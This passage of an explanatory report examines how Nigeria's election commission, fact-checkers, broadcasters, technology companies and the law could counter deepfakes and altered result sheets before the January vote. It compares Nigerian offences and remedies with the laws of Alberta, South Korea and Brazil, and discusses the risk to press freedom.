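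The fake could do further damage on Saturday morning if polling units open late. TheNigeriaLawyer reports that in the Abuja area council elections of February 2026, only 45 per cent of polling units had opened by 8.30 a.m., although all were open by 10. A voter who half believes the voice note and finds no officials at the polling unit may go home. INEC's denial should therefore tell people to wait if officials are late, and broadcasters should repeat it at breakfast time.

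INEC could make a fake easier to correct by acting before it appears. The Guardian Nigeria reports that Amupitan wants communication to start early, not after rumours appear. In the first week of January, INEC could tell voters who would announce a genuine postponement and where.

### An altered result sheet spreads before collation ends

In the second invented example, Party A wins a polling unit by 43 votes on Saturday 16 January. The presiding officer announces the score at 4 p.m., the party agents sign the result sheet and take their copies, and the officer uploads a scan to IReV half an hour later. At 7 p.m. an edited photograph of the sheet appears on Facebook and WhatsApp. It shows Party B winning and is captioned with a claim that INEC changed the result.

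| | Edited photograph | Scan on IReV | Party A agent's copy | Party B agent's copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accredited voters | 214 | 214 | 214 | 214 |
| Party A | 71 | 121 | 121 | 121 |
| Party B | 128 | 78 | 78 | 78 |
| Rejected ballots | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Total ballots | 205 | 205 | 205 | 205 |

People who heard the officer announce the score will notice a fake result first. A journalist or fact-checker who was not there can find the polling unit on IReV and check that its picture and the circulating one show the same unit and election. Voters choose the president and the National Assembly on the same day, so a genuine Senate sheet with a false caption could pass for a presidential one.

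The next step is to compare the photograph with the scan, checking the scores in figures and in words, the signatures and the stamp. Adding up the votes does not help, because the forger kept the total at 205. The best evidence is the copy held by Party B's agent, since Party B has no reason to hide its victory. If that copy matches the scan, the photograph is almost certainly fake. If both agents' copies match each other but differ from the scan, the officer may have uploaded the wrong sheet or an altered one, and INEC should investigate.

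By 8 p.m. INEC's state office could publish a statement with a link to the scan, and a fact-checker could post the two pictures side by side in an image small enough to forward on WhatsApp. Radio presenters can read out the name of the polling unit and the correct score, which is more useful than a link to IReV for listeners without internet access.

The photograph should not change the official total, because the ward collation officer works from the paper sheet. If an agent disputes the figures, the officer must consult the original form, the accreditation data stored on and transmitted from the BVAS, and the transmitted result, according to *From Accreditation to Declaration* (2026), a guide from the Policy and Legal Advocacy Centre (PLAC). The bigger danger is that the photograph could anger a crowd outside the collation centre.

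### What if the upload is late?

If the polling unit has no network and IReV is still empty at 7 p.m., a fact-checker can use the two agents' copies and any video of the announcement. If these agree, they are good evidence against the photograph. If the agents' copies disagree and nobody filmed the count, the fact-checker should call the result unconfirmed, and newsrooms should not publish either version as fact.

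Recent elections give some idea of how often a result sheet would be missing from IReV. INEC says it uploaded more than 99 per cent of polling-unit results on election day in Anambra State's governorship election. After the Abuja elections, the figure was just over 93 per cent by the following afternoon. At Abuja's rate, about 12,400 of Nigeria's 176,846 polling units would have no presidential result sheet on IReV a day after voting. Anambra's rate would leave fewer than 1,800. Both elections were much smaller than January's, so the national figure could be worse.

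An uploaded sheet may also be unreadable. Trust Radio's *INEC's Broken Promises* reports that more than 14,000 sheets from the 2023 election, equivalent to about 8 per cent of polling units, were too blurry to read. INEC's new system is supposed to reject blurred pictures, so this should happen less often in January.

If the genuine scan is not uploaded until midnight, people who saw the fake at 7 p.m. may think INEC produced the scan to cover up a theft. INEC could reduce this suspicion by publishing a running list of the polling units whose results it is still waiting for, with the reason for each delay.

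### A real dispute in Kwali

INEC faced a similar dispute after the Abuja elections on 21 February 2026. Social media posts alleged that a polling unit at Kuroko Health Centre, in Kwali, had recorded 1,219 votes. *FCT Poll* (Ohanusi, 2026) reported the following Wednesday that Aminu Idris, the Resident Electoral Commissioner, had called the claim false.

INEC said the presiding officer had written 122 votes for a party instead of 121 and then corrected the sheet, according to Political Economist's *INEC enhances BVAS system to prevent election result tampering*. The untidy correction may have made 121 look like 1,219. Voice of Nigeria reports that INEC corrected the error before ward collation and that the right figure went onto form EC8B.

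If INEC's account is right, nobody forged anything, and a deepfake detector would not have helped. The public also could not check all the evidence INEC cited, because ward forms do not appear on IReV. Idris may have issued his statement before Ohanusi's report, but INEC was handling only a small local election. In January it could face dozens of such disputes on the same night.

### Fact-checkers, broadcasters and observers

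Participants in the May drill said civil society groups and fact-checkers are often faster than regulators at exposing viral falsehoods. allAfrica reports that Dubawa will make educational videos for the Election Centre, which TikTok developed with INEC as a section of its app. These could teach viewers how to check a result sheet before they see a fake one. Africa Check is already checking campaign claims but does not appear to have announced a separate plan for election day.

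Fact-checkers can save time by sharing the work. Rosemary Ajayi, who leads the Digital Africa Research and Safety Lab, told the May meeting that the Nigerian Fact-Checking Coalition was a good example of groups pooling their resources. Her organisation plans to issue regular bulletins on digital risks. She complained, however, that groups that find a threat have to approach each regulator separately, which would waste time on the eve of a vote.

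Innocent reported that in September Amupitan told editors to set up fact-checking desks and buy detection software, and said "it is vastly more important to be right than to be first". Precious (2026) reported in *2027 elections* that TikTok and the Nigeria Union of Journalists have trained more than 300 journalists. But Nigeria has more than 800 radio and television stations, so even if all those journalists worked in broadcasting, there would be fewer than one trained journalist for every two stations.

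The National Broadcasting Commission, which regulates broadcasters, is preparing guidelines on AI-generated content and plans to monitor broadcasts in real time. The International Press Centre, a Nigerian media group, is tracking broadcasters and more than 20 newspapers and news sites for false information and hate speech. This monitoring should help catch fakes that have moved from WhatsApp to the news.

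Observers can check results on a larger scale. Yiaga Africa's dashboard analyses the sheets on IReV as they arrive, but it is not useful if IReV fails. Yiaga Africa also uses reports from a sample of polling units to estimate whether the declared result reflects the votes cast. This estimate could expose a false national total, but Yiaga Africa releases it only after INEC has announced the result, so it would not stop a fake victory announcement on Saturday night. The estimate also cannot verify the score at an individual polling unit. The Nigeria Civil Society Situation Room, an alliance of more than 70 civic groups, could help pass on reports from places where Yiaga Africa has no observers.

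### Has INEC formed its coalition?

At the AI and Democracy Forum in October, INEC proposed an Electoral Information Integrity Coalition of media organisations, editors, fact-checkers, civic groups and telecommunications companies, according to allAfrica. The coalition is probably not operating yet, as INEC has not announced any members, a leader or a first meeting. On 3 December, INEC was still calling for closer collaboration with the media, according to Ezekiel Obi (2026) in *2027 elections*. Onah (2026) reported the same day, in *INEC tasks CSOs, media on misinformation to reduce tension*, that INEC had also appealed to civic groups.

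INEC had already proposed a national "coordination mechanism" at a meeting in May, before the October forum. Agencies would use it to share information and issue the same message. Regulators at the meeting considered whether institutions could respond quickly enough to fast-moving disinformation, and the group assigned the question concluded that they could not. It blamed slow social media companies, weak coordination and uncertainty over who should speak to the public.

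The Centre for Crisis Communication, a Nigerian organisation, launched an Election Information Integrity Forum around the start of December, allAfrica reports. The forum has a similar name to INEC's coalition but is separate from it, although the two could work together.

The telecommunications companies may be the most valuable members of INEC's proposed coalition because they could text a correction to every phone in a state, including phones without internet access. Voters would not need to be in the right WhatsApp group to receive it. INEC could arrange this before January without a formal coalition, but it would need to agree on the wording and the sender's name in advance because forgers can also send text messages.

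### What have the technology companies promised?

Microsoft has made the most specific promise, which is to load INEC's final candidate list into its systems so that its AI tools won't make misleading images of the candidates. Dave Liechtman, who directs its global election work, explained the plan at the October forum, allAfrica reports. *Microsoft, Google strengthen election safeguards* (Taiwo-Obalonye, 2026) reports that Microsoft also offered to join a local election situation room.

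| Company | Commitment for 2027 | Use in the two examples |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Restrict AI images of candidates; offer to join a situation room | The image limits would not help; staff in a situation room might |
| Google | Strengthen safeguards against digital manipulation; support INEC against false claims | Unclear without details |
| Meta | Support INEC against false claims | Could help to remove or label public posts, but not to find private WhatsApp messages |
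| TikTok | Election Centre, fact-checking partnerships, journalist training and limits on political advertising | Could show voters the right date and explain how to check a result |
| X | No specific plan announced | Unclear |

The candidate list would not block any of the four fakes that Amupitan fears most, because none of them depicts a candidate. The list also applies only to Microsoft's tools, so a forger could use another company's. It is still worthwhile against invented rallies and meetings, and INEC could ask Microsoft to add INEC's commissioners to it.

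Meta says its general election measures include notices at the top of Facebook and Instagram feeds that direct people to voting information. A notice saying "Voting is tomorrow" would be a good way to correct the cloned commissioner's announcement, but Meta does not appear to have promised one for Nigeria.

Before the 2023 election, technology companies agreed with the Nigerian government to mark results from unofficial sources as unverified and to make official posts more prominent, Nairametrics reports. They do not appear to have renewed the agreement publicly. Such a label would slow the spread of the altered sheet in the second example, but it could also cast doubt on a genuine photograph taken by a party agent.

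None of the five companies appears to have published a response time for this election or the number of moderators it has for Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Pidgin. The October forum asked them to strengthen moderation in Nigerian languages. The organisers of the May drill had treated moderation in these languages as a likely weakness. In one scenario, false voting instructions spread in two local languages while a social media company's queue of urgent requests was already full.

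NITDA says it has kept "48-hour communication channels" with the companies in past elections. If that means a reply within 48 hours, it is too slow for a fake posted on the eve of a vote. NITDA attributes delays to the companies' internal reviews and to time differences.

INEC's cybersecurity talks with Microsoft and Google also matter here, because voters cannot compare a suspicious sheet with the scan if an attack takes IReV offline. NITDA plans to test INEC's systems for weaknesses before the vote. South Africa's election commission has one partnership with Google, Meta and Microsoft against online disinformation, according to Channel Africa's *SA’s IEC partners with tech giants to fight online disinformation*. In Nigeria the three companies made their pledges at different forums, Suleiman reported, so INEC still has to turn them into one procedure.

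### Do corrections work?

Corrections change what people believe, at least when people see them. *The global effectiveness of fact-checking* (Porter and Wood, 2021) reports experiments run at the same time in Nigeria, South Africa, Argentina and the United Kingdom. The experiments tested 22 fact-checks by randomly assigning participants to see a false claim, the claim followed by a fact-check, or neither. The fact-checks reduced belief in the claims by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, and most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. Seeing a false claim without a correction raised belief by less than 0.07 points.

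This is encouraging for Nigeria, but the researchers showed people the fact-checks directly, and INEC would find reaching people the hardest part. The fact-checks also came from independent organisations, whereas INEC is an election commission with low public trust.

*Countering misinformation via WhatsApp* (Bowles, Larreguy and Liu, 2020) describes an experiment in Zimbabwe in which a trusted civic group sent its newsletter subscribers WhatsApp messages correcting false claims about COVID-19. The researchers randomized when subscribers received the messages, then surveyed 864 of them. The messages improved people's knowledge by 0.26 standard deviations, a modest but useful amount. They also reduced the estimated share of people breaking lockdown rules by 30 percentage points, which suggests that WhatsApp messages can change what people do as well as what they know.

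Those subscribers had chosen to hear from the group, so its messages had an advantage that INEC's would lack. In the first example, a church, mosque or traders' association might persuade more people than INEC could, if INEC gave it the facts quickly.

Correcting a fake quickly is harder. *Hoaxy* (Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues, 2016) tracked links to false stories and fact-checks on Twitter and found that people typically shared the fact-checks 10 to 20 hours later. The study is ten years old and covered mainly American material. But if the cloned voice note appeared at 7 p.m. on Friday, the same delay would bring the correction between 5 a.m. and 3 p.m. on Saturday. The end of that range is after 2.30 p.m., when polling units closed in 2023.

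INEC should be able to correct a fake postponement announcement with less delay than that. There is little Nigerian evidence on correcting fake results. Nobody appears to have measured how many people who saw the Kwali claim also saw INEC's correction, or how many of them believed it.

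## What can the law do about election deepfakes?

Nigerian courts can punish people who make or spread several kinds of election deepfake, but probably not before the vote. INEC does not appear to have the power to order a social media company to remove a deepfake. The most useful offences in the Electoral Act cover false statements and forged documents made with any technology.

### Does the Electoral Act mention AI?

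Nigeria's Electoral Act 2026 does not mention AI or synthetic media in its sections on campaigning and electoral offences, or in any of its 156 section headings. *An Overview Of Key Innovations In The Electoral Act, 2026*, by Kuti, Wilson-Okereke and colleagues, discusses digital party registers, higher spending limits and compulsory BVAS accreditation among the main changes from the previous law, but mentions no rule on AI.

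This matters less because a ban on false statements applies to a cloned voice as much as to a printed leaflet. Such a ban can also cover cheap fakes, which a law on AI would miss. The table gives the closest offence for each of two fakes about candidates and the four fakes that Amupitan fears most.

| Fake | Closest offence | What a prosecutor must prove | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A candidate's cloned voice announces a withdrawal | Section 127(b) | The claim was false, and the publisher knew this or was reckless | Up to 200,000 naira, six months in prison, or both |
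| A video shows a candidate taking a bribe | Section 127(c) | It was a false statement about character or conduct, calculated to affect the candidate's chances, and the publisher had no reasonable grounds to believe it | Same as above |
| An official announces a false result | Section 124(4) | The publisher knew the result was false, or it differed from the signed certificate of return | Four years in prison |
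| An altered result sheet | Section 119(1) | The person forged a result form | Up to two years in prison |
| A forged letter postpones the election | Section 132(c) | A "fraudulent device" prevented or impeded voting | 2 million naira or three years in prison |
| A cloned voice orders staff to tamper with voting devices | None fits well; section 132(c) might | As above, so somebody's vote must have been affected | As above |

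Section 127 is the main protection for candidates. Anyone who fakes a recording of a candidate withdrawing knows the claim is false. A supporter who forwards it without checking may be reckless, so a popular fake could in theory produce thousands of offenders. The test for attacks on a candidate's character is more lenient, because a convincing recording of the candidate's own voice might give people reasonable grounds to believe the claim. Section 127 would probably not cover an AI-generated rally crowd, since it is not a statement about a withdrawal or anyone's character.

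The fine is also small. Party insiders told the BBC that one payment for false stories before the 2023 election reached 20 million naira, a hundred times the maximum fine under section 127. Prison may worry people more. Anyone who helps with the offence also commits it, as does a candidate who knew about the fake and consented to it, so prosecutors can charge them as well as the influencer who posted it.

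The offence of publishing a false result carries a much harsher penalty. One part of it bans publishing a result that differs from the certificate of return, the document INEC gives to the winner, and does not require the publisher to know about the difference. An observer who posted a wrong total by mistake could therefore be at risk, although a court might well require proof of intent.

The same offence may not cover fake results for a mock election. According to allAfrica, a speech given on Amupitan's behalf on 3 December cited such results, which the website neis.ng had circulated. The Act defines an election as one held under the Act, which seems to exclude a mock one.

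The law can punish printing a false result form much more heavily than posting an edited photograph of one. Printing a false form without authority carries a fine of up to 75 million naira, at least ten years in prison, or both. Editing a photograph of a real form and posting it to a million people carries at most two years in prison, and only if a court accepts that the edited picture is a forged form.

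### The rules on campaigning

Section 96 of the Electoral Act bars abusive or slanderous campaign language that is likely to provoke violence. A candidate who breaks this rule faces a fine of up to 5 million naira or 12 months in prison, and a party faces a 10 million naira fine for a first offence. Section 101 bans campaigning on religious, tribal or sectional grounds. It applies to individuals and associations as well as candidates, so it could cover a fake that turns one ethnic group against another to win votes. Both sections can also apply to genuine recordings.

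Section 100 could apply to many more people. From 24 hours before polling day, it bans anyone from circulating material, true or false, that promotes or opposes a candidate or party in any print or electronic medium. An individual who does so faces a fine of between 3 million and 5 million naira, six months in prison, or both. The minimum fine is 15 times the maximum for falsely announcing a candidate's withdrawal.

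INEC's *Regulations and Guidelines for Political Parties, 2026* treat social media posts and internet advertising as campaigning, so the ban on abusive language and hate speech applies to them. The clauses on rallies and campaigns contain no rule on AI, not even a requirement to label AI-generated pictures. Parties must also follow a Political Parties Code of Conduct, but INEC does not appear to have announced an AI rule in it. The National Broadcasting Commission's rules bind parties too, and could soon include the guidelines on AI content that the commission is preparing.

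INEC could add a labelling rule without waiting for the National Assembly, because section 99 of the Act requires parties and candidates to campaign under rules that INEC sets. But section 99 sets no penalty for breaking those rules. INEC could still name a party that used an unlabelled fake, which might embarrass the party during a campaign.

### Cybercrime and data protection

The Cybercrimes Act 2015 has caused far more controversy than the Electoral Act. Section 24 originally covered "grossly offensive" messages and false messages meant to annoy or insult. In 2022 the court of ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, ruled in a case brought by SERAP that the section violated freedom of expression and ordered Nigeria to amend it.

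The National Assembly narrowed the section in 2024. It now covers pornographic messages and knowingly false messages sent to cause a breakdown of law and order or a threat to life. The maximum penalty is three years in prison, a fine of 7 million naira, or both. The fake broadcast about soldiers guarding cattle after the Yelwata massacre might qualify if prosecutors could prove that its maker wanted violence. A fake announcement that a candidate had withdrawn would be a much weaker case.

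Section 22 of the same Act suits cloned voices better because it covers fraudulent impersonation, including impersonation meant to gain an advantage or to disadvantage the person impersonated.

A candidate could also use the Nigeria Data Protection Act 2023, because a recognisable voice or face is personal data and anyone who processes it generally needs a lawful basis, such as consent. The candidate could complain to the regulator, the NDPC, which can investigate and order an organisation to comply. The Act exempts purely personal use and makes allowances for journalism and art. It would work better against a campaign firm that cloned a candidate's voice than against an anonymous WhatsApp user.

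### A cloned candidate withdraws from the race

Suppose that on Wednesday 13 January a voice note spreads in Kano in which a Senate candidate appears to say she has withdrawn and wants her supporters to vote for a rival. This would resemble the fake video of Catherine Connolly in Ireland.

Anyone can report the voice note, but the candidate has the best evidence. She should give the police and INEC a copy, with the number that sent it and the time it arrived. INEC can check the claimed withdrawal against its own records, because parties handle withdrawals through its portal, using access codes that it gives to their national chairmen and secretaries.

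The police would have to find out who made the recording. This is the hardest part, because the person who sent it to the candidate may be just one of many who forwarded it. If the police find a suspect, INEC's lawyers can prosecute under the Electoral Act in a magistrate's court or High Court in the state where the offence took place. If the forger was in Lagos and the voters were in Kano, the defence might dispute which state that was.

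| Route | Who acts | Court or agency | What could happen before 16 January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electoral Act charge | Police investigate, INEC's lawyers prosecute | Magistrate's court or High Court | An arrest, but hardly a verdict |
| Cybercrimes Act charge | Police investigate, police or government lawyers prosecute | Federal High Court | An arrest, but hardly a verdict |
| Data protection complaint | The candidate | NDPC | Probably nothing visible |
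| Request for an injunction | The candidate | High Court | Perhaps an order against a known sender or platform |
| Election petition | The candidate or her party | Election tribunal | Nothing, because a petition follows the result |

An urgent injunction is the only court route likely to stop anyone from sharing the recording before the vote. It would do little against unknown people in private groups. Three days is also a short time to find a judge, serve the order and persuade a foreign company to obey it.

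A denial from the candidate herself would be faster, but by Friday she would have to word it carefully. Saying that she has not withdrawn probably only corrects a falsehood, but adding that people should vote for her may break the section 100 ban on late campaigning. INEC or a radio station could safely confirm that her name is still on the ballot.

If she loses, she or her party can challenge the result at an election tribunal, or at the Court of Appeal in a presidential race. She would have to argue that corrupt practices or breaches of the Act made the election invalid, or that the winner did not get the highest number of lawful votes. A recording made by an unknown person may not establish either ground, even if it lost her thousands of votes.

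If the court decides that the candidate's petition falls outside the permitted grounds, it must impose a penalty of at least 10 million naira on her and at least 5 million on her lawyer. Her penalty would be at least fifty times the maximum fine for the person who faked her withdrawal.

### Can INEC order a platform to remove a post?

INEC probably cannot force social media companies to act against election deepfakes. The Electoral Act's sections on INEC's functions, campaigning and offences contain no such power. INEC can issue regulations to carry out the Act, but its rules for parties bind parties and candidates, not the companies that run Facebook or X.

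INEC can still ask a company to remove a post, and it is more likely to succeed if it can point to an offence. Under NITDA's 2022 code of practice, online platforms should remove unlawful material after a notice from an authorised government agency. A deepfake that falsely shows a candidate withdrawing is clearly unlawful, because section 127 specifically mentions false withdrawals. A deepfake that exaggerates the size of a rally crowd is much harder to call unlawful, so its removal would depend on the company's own policies.

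The National Assembly's *National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill, 2025* (2025) would give regulators more leverage. Platforms would generally not be liable for what their users post, but they would lose that protection if a regulator told them that someone was using a post or link for an unlawful act and they failed to remove it "expeditiously". The bill sets no deadline in hours. It also has a chapter on regulating AI, with enforcement orders and annual impact reports. The published version is a bill rather than an Act, so INEC should not plan on using it in January.

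An earlier bill went much further but never became law. The *Protection from Internet Falsehoods and Manipulation and Other Related Matters Bill 2019* (2019), sponsored by Senator Mohammad Sani Musa, would have made it a crime to spread a false statement that was likely to influence an election. Individuals would have faced up to three years in prison, a fine of up to 300,000 naira, or both. Courts could have ordered people to publish corrections or stop spreading a claim, even if they had no reason to think it was false. If someone disobeyed, a court could have ordered internet providers to block the site.

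Musa's bill also covered false statements likely to "diminish public confidence" in the performance of a public function, which could have included a mistaken complaint about INEC. The bill was also poorly drafted. It set fines of up to 10 million naira a day for internet providers that ignored a blocking order, but capped the total at 5 million.

### Alberta, South Korea and Brazil

The Canadian province of Alberta has had a law on election deepfakes since 16 April 2026. According to Elections Alberta's *Election Finances and Contributions Disclosure Act Summary of Changes* (2026), a recording or picture counts as a deepfake only if it meets these conditions:

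- It depicts one of the people the law protects, who include candidates, party leaders, ministers and election officials.
- It is realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe it.
- The person did not do or say what it shows.
- It depends substantially on technology, rather than on another person's skill at impersonation.

Alberta bans creating or sharing such a deepfake without the depicted person's consent if it is likely or intended to mislead voters. The province's election commissioner can order a person or organisation to stop and to destroy the material. Ignoring the order can cost an individual up to 10,000 Canadian dollars a day and an organisation up to 100,000. The chief electoral officer can also have a deepfake removed.

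A similar law in Nigeria would cover deepfakes of Resident Electoral Commissioners as well as candidates. It would not cover an old video with a false caption, because the person in it really said those words. Alberta's law is less than eight months old, so it is too early to know whether fast orders reduce the harm.

Since January 2024, South Korea has banned realistic AI-made material in election campaigning during the 90 days before a vote, even if it is labelled. Offenders face up to seven years in prison or a fine of up to 50 million won. The election commission found 129 violations between 29 January and 16 February 2024. That count shows that officials enforced the ban, but it doesn't measure how many fakes the ban prevented. The ban is simple to explain, but it can apply to a harmless clip as well as a vicious fake if both look real.

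Brazil gives the strongest powers to its Superior Electoral Court, which runs elections and judges disputes about them. In 2024 the court banned deepfakes in campaigns. A candidate who uses one can lose their registration or, after winning, their office. Under rules from 2022, the court can order platforms to remove serious falsehoods about the electoral process within two hours, or one hour close to the vote, and fine them for each hour of delay.

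Two hours is fast enough to help, given that the head of the UK's Electoral Commission thinks a deepfake takes about three hours to go viral. But Brazil's system needs judges who are available at night and platforms that take the fines seriously, and Nigeria has neither in place for January.

### Journalists already face cybercrime charges

The main objection to stronger powers is that Nigerian officials have used existing ones against journalists. On 10 November 2026 a federal court in Abuja sent Daniel Ojukwu, a reporter for the Foundation for Investigative Journalism (FIJ), to prison to await his next hearing. He had pleaded not guilty to 12 counts of cybercrime and criminal defamation, according to allAfrica's *Nigerian Court Detains Journalist Daniel Ojukwu On Cybercrime Charges* (2026). On 1 December the court also remanded Fisayo Soyombo, the FIJ's founder, who faces the same charges,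 according to allAfrica's *Nigeria Remands FIJ Founder Fisayo Soyombo As Reporter Daniel Ojukwu Remains Detained* (2026).

The charges concern 2023 reports alleging corruption in projects run by a presidential office, and do not involve deepfakes. According to allAfrica, nineteen civil society groups have asked the attorney-general to end the prosecution and the National Assembly to repeal section 24. Because the reports predate the 2024 amendment, the case may offer little guidance on how courts will read the narrower wording.

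In another case, security officers seized Stanley Ugagbe, a journalist at Secret Reporters, from a taxi in Abuja on 1 July. A court then ordered two months of detention before his trial on cybercrime and defamation charges, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria Jails Journalist for 2 Months Pending Trial Over Corruption Reporting* (2026). Detention of that length could keep a reporter from covering the rest of an election campaign, even if the court later acquits them.

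The government also suspended an entire platform, Twitter, in June 2021, days after the company deleted a post by President Buhari. The ban lasted seven months, and the ECOWAS court later ruled it unlawful.

Babatunde, who has himself warned about deepfakes, argues against using criminal law in this way. *The scary criminalisation of Freedom of Expression in West Africa* (Babatunde, 2026) says that people cannot hold leaders to account if asking questions might get them detained. At the CJID summit on 25 November, Norway's ambassador, Svein Baera, also called for journalists and fact-checkers to be able to work without intimidation, allAfrica reports.

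Disu, the police chief, sees journalists and fact-checkers as allies. In his keynote address at CJID's Media and Development Conference in November, he praised CJID and Dubawa for their work on AI-generated disinformation (Mohammed, 2026, *IGP commends CJID, DUBAWA for exposing emerging threats to electoral integrity*). He warned that fabricated videos and doctored audio could also distort political participation.

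On 3 December Disu added more examples, including fabricated statements by public officials, false reports of attacks on polling units and premature announcements of results. He said the damage could be hard to reverse even after someone had debunked the claim, allAfrica reports.

Disu's list also included "fabricated allegations of electoral manipulation", but on election night a police officer often can't know which allegations are fabricated. According to allAfrica, Disu told the same audience that election reporting should not undermine confidence in democratic institutions, and also pledged to protect journalists' rights. Accurate reports about the missing result sheets in 2023 also undermined confidence. If police treat undermining confidence as the offence, they could arrest people for telling the truth.

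### Would a narrow law on impersonation be safer?

Supporters of new rules can reply that a law against impersonation need not restrict investigative journalism. A report that accuses an official of corruption does not impersonate the official. Under a definition like Alberta's, the reports by Soyombo and Ojukwu would not be deepfakes even if every allegation in them were wrong. The definition also allows a comedian to imitate a candidate, and it allows satirical pictures that nobody could reasonably believe.

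This is a good reply, and it makes a narrow law much better than Musa's bill or the old section 24. But it doesn't settle who decides whether a recording is fake. In the "Yes Daddy" dispute, an official with Alberta's powers would have had to rule on a tape that experts and Obi's own campaign disagreed about. A politician caught on a genuine recording could exploit the liar's dividend by demanding its removal as a deepfake, and a wrong order would legally suppress real evidence.

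It would be particularly awkward for INEC to judge such cases, because one of the candidates appointed its chairman. A court could review each removal order within a day or two, and INEC could publish the orders with its reasons so journalists could challenge mistakes. Even with these safeguards, the power would work best for claims that officials can check against records, such as a postponed election or a candidate's withdrawal. If a recording is said to capture a private conversation with no witnesses, it would be safer to leave it online alongside the denial.
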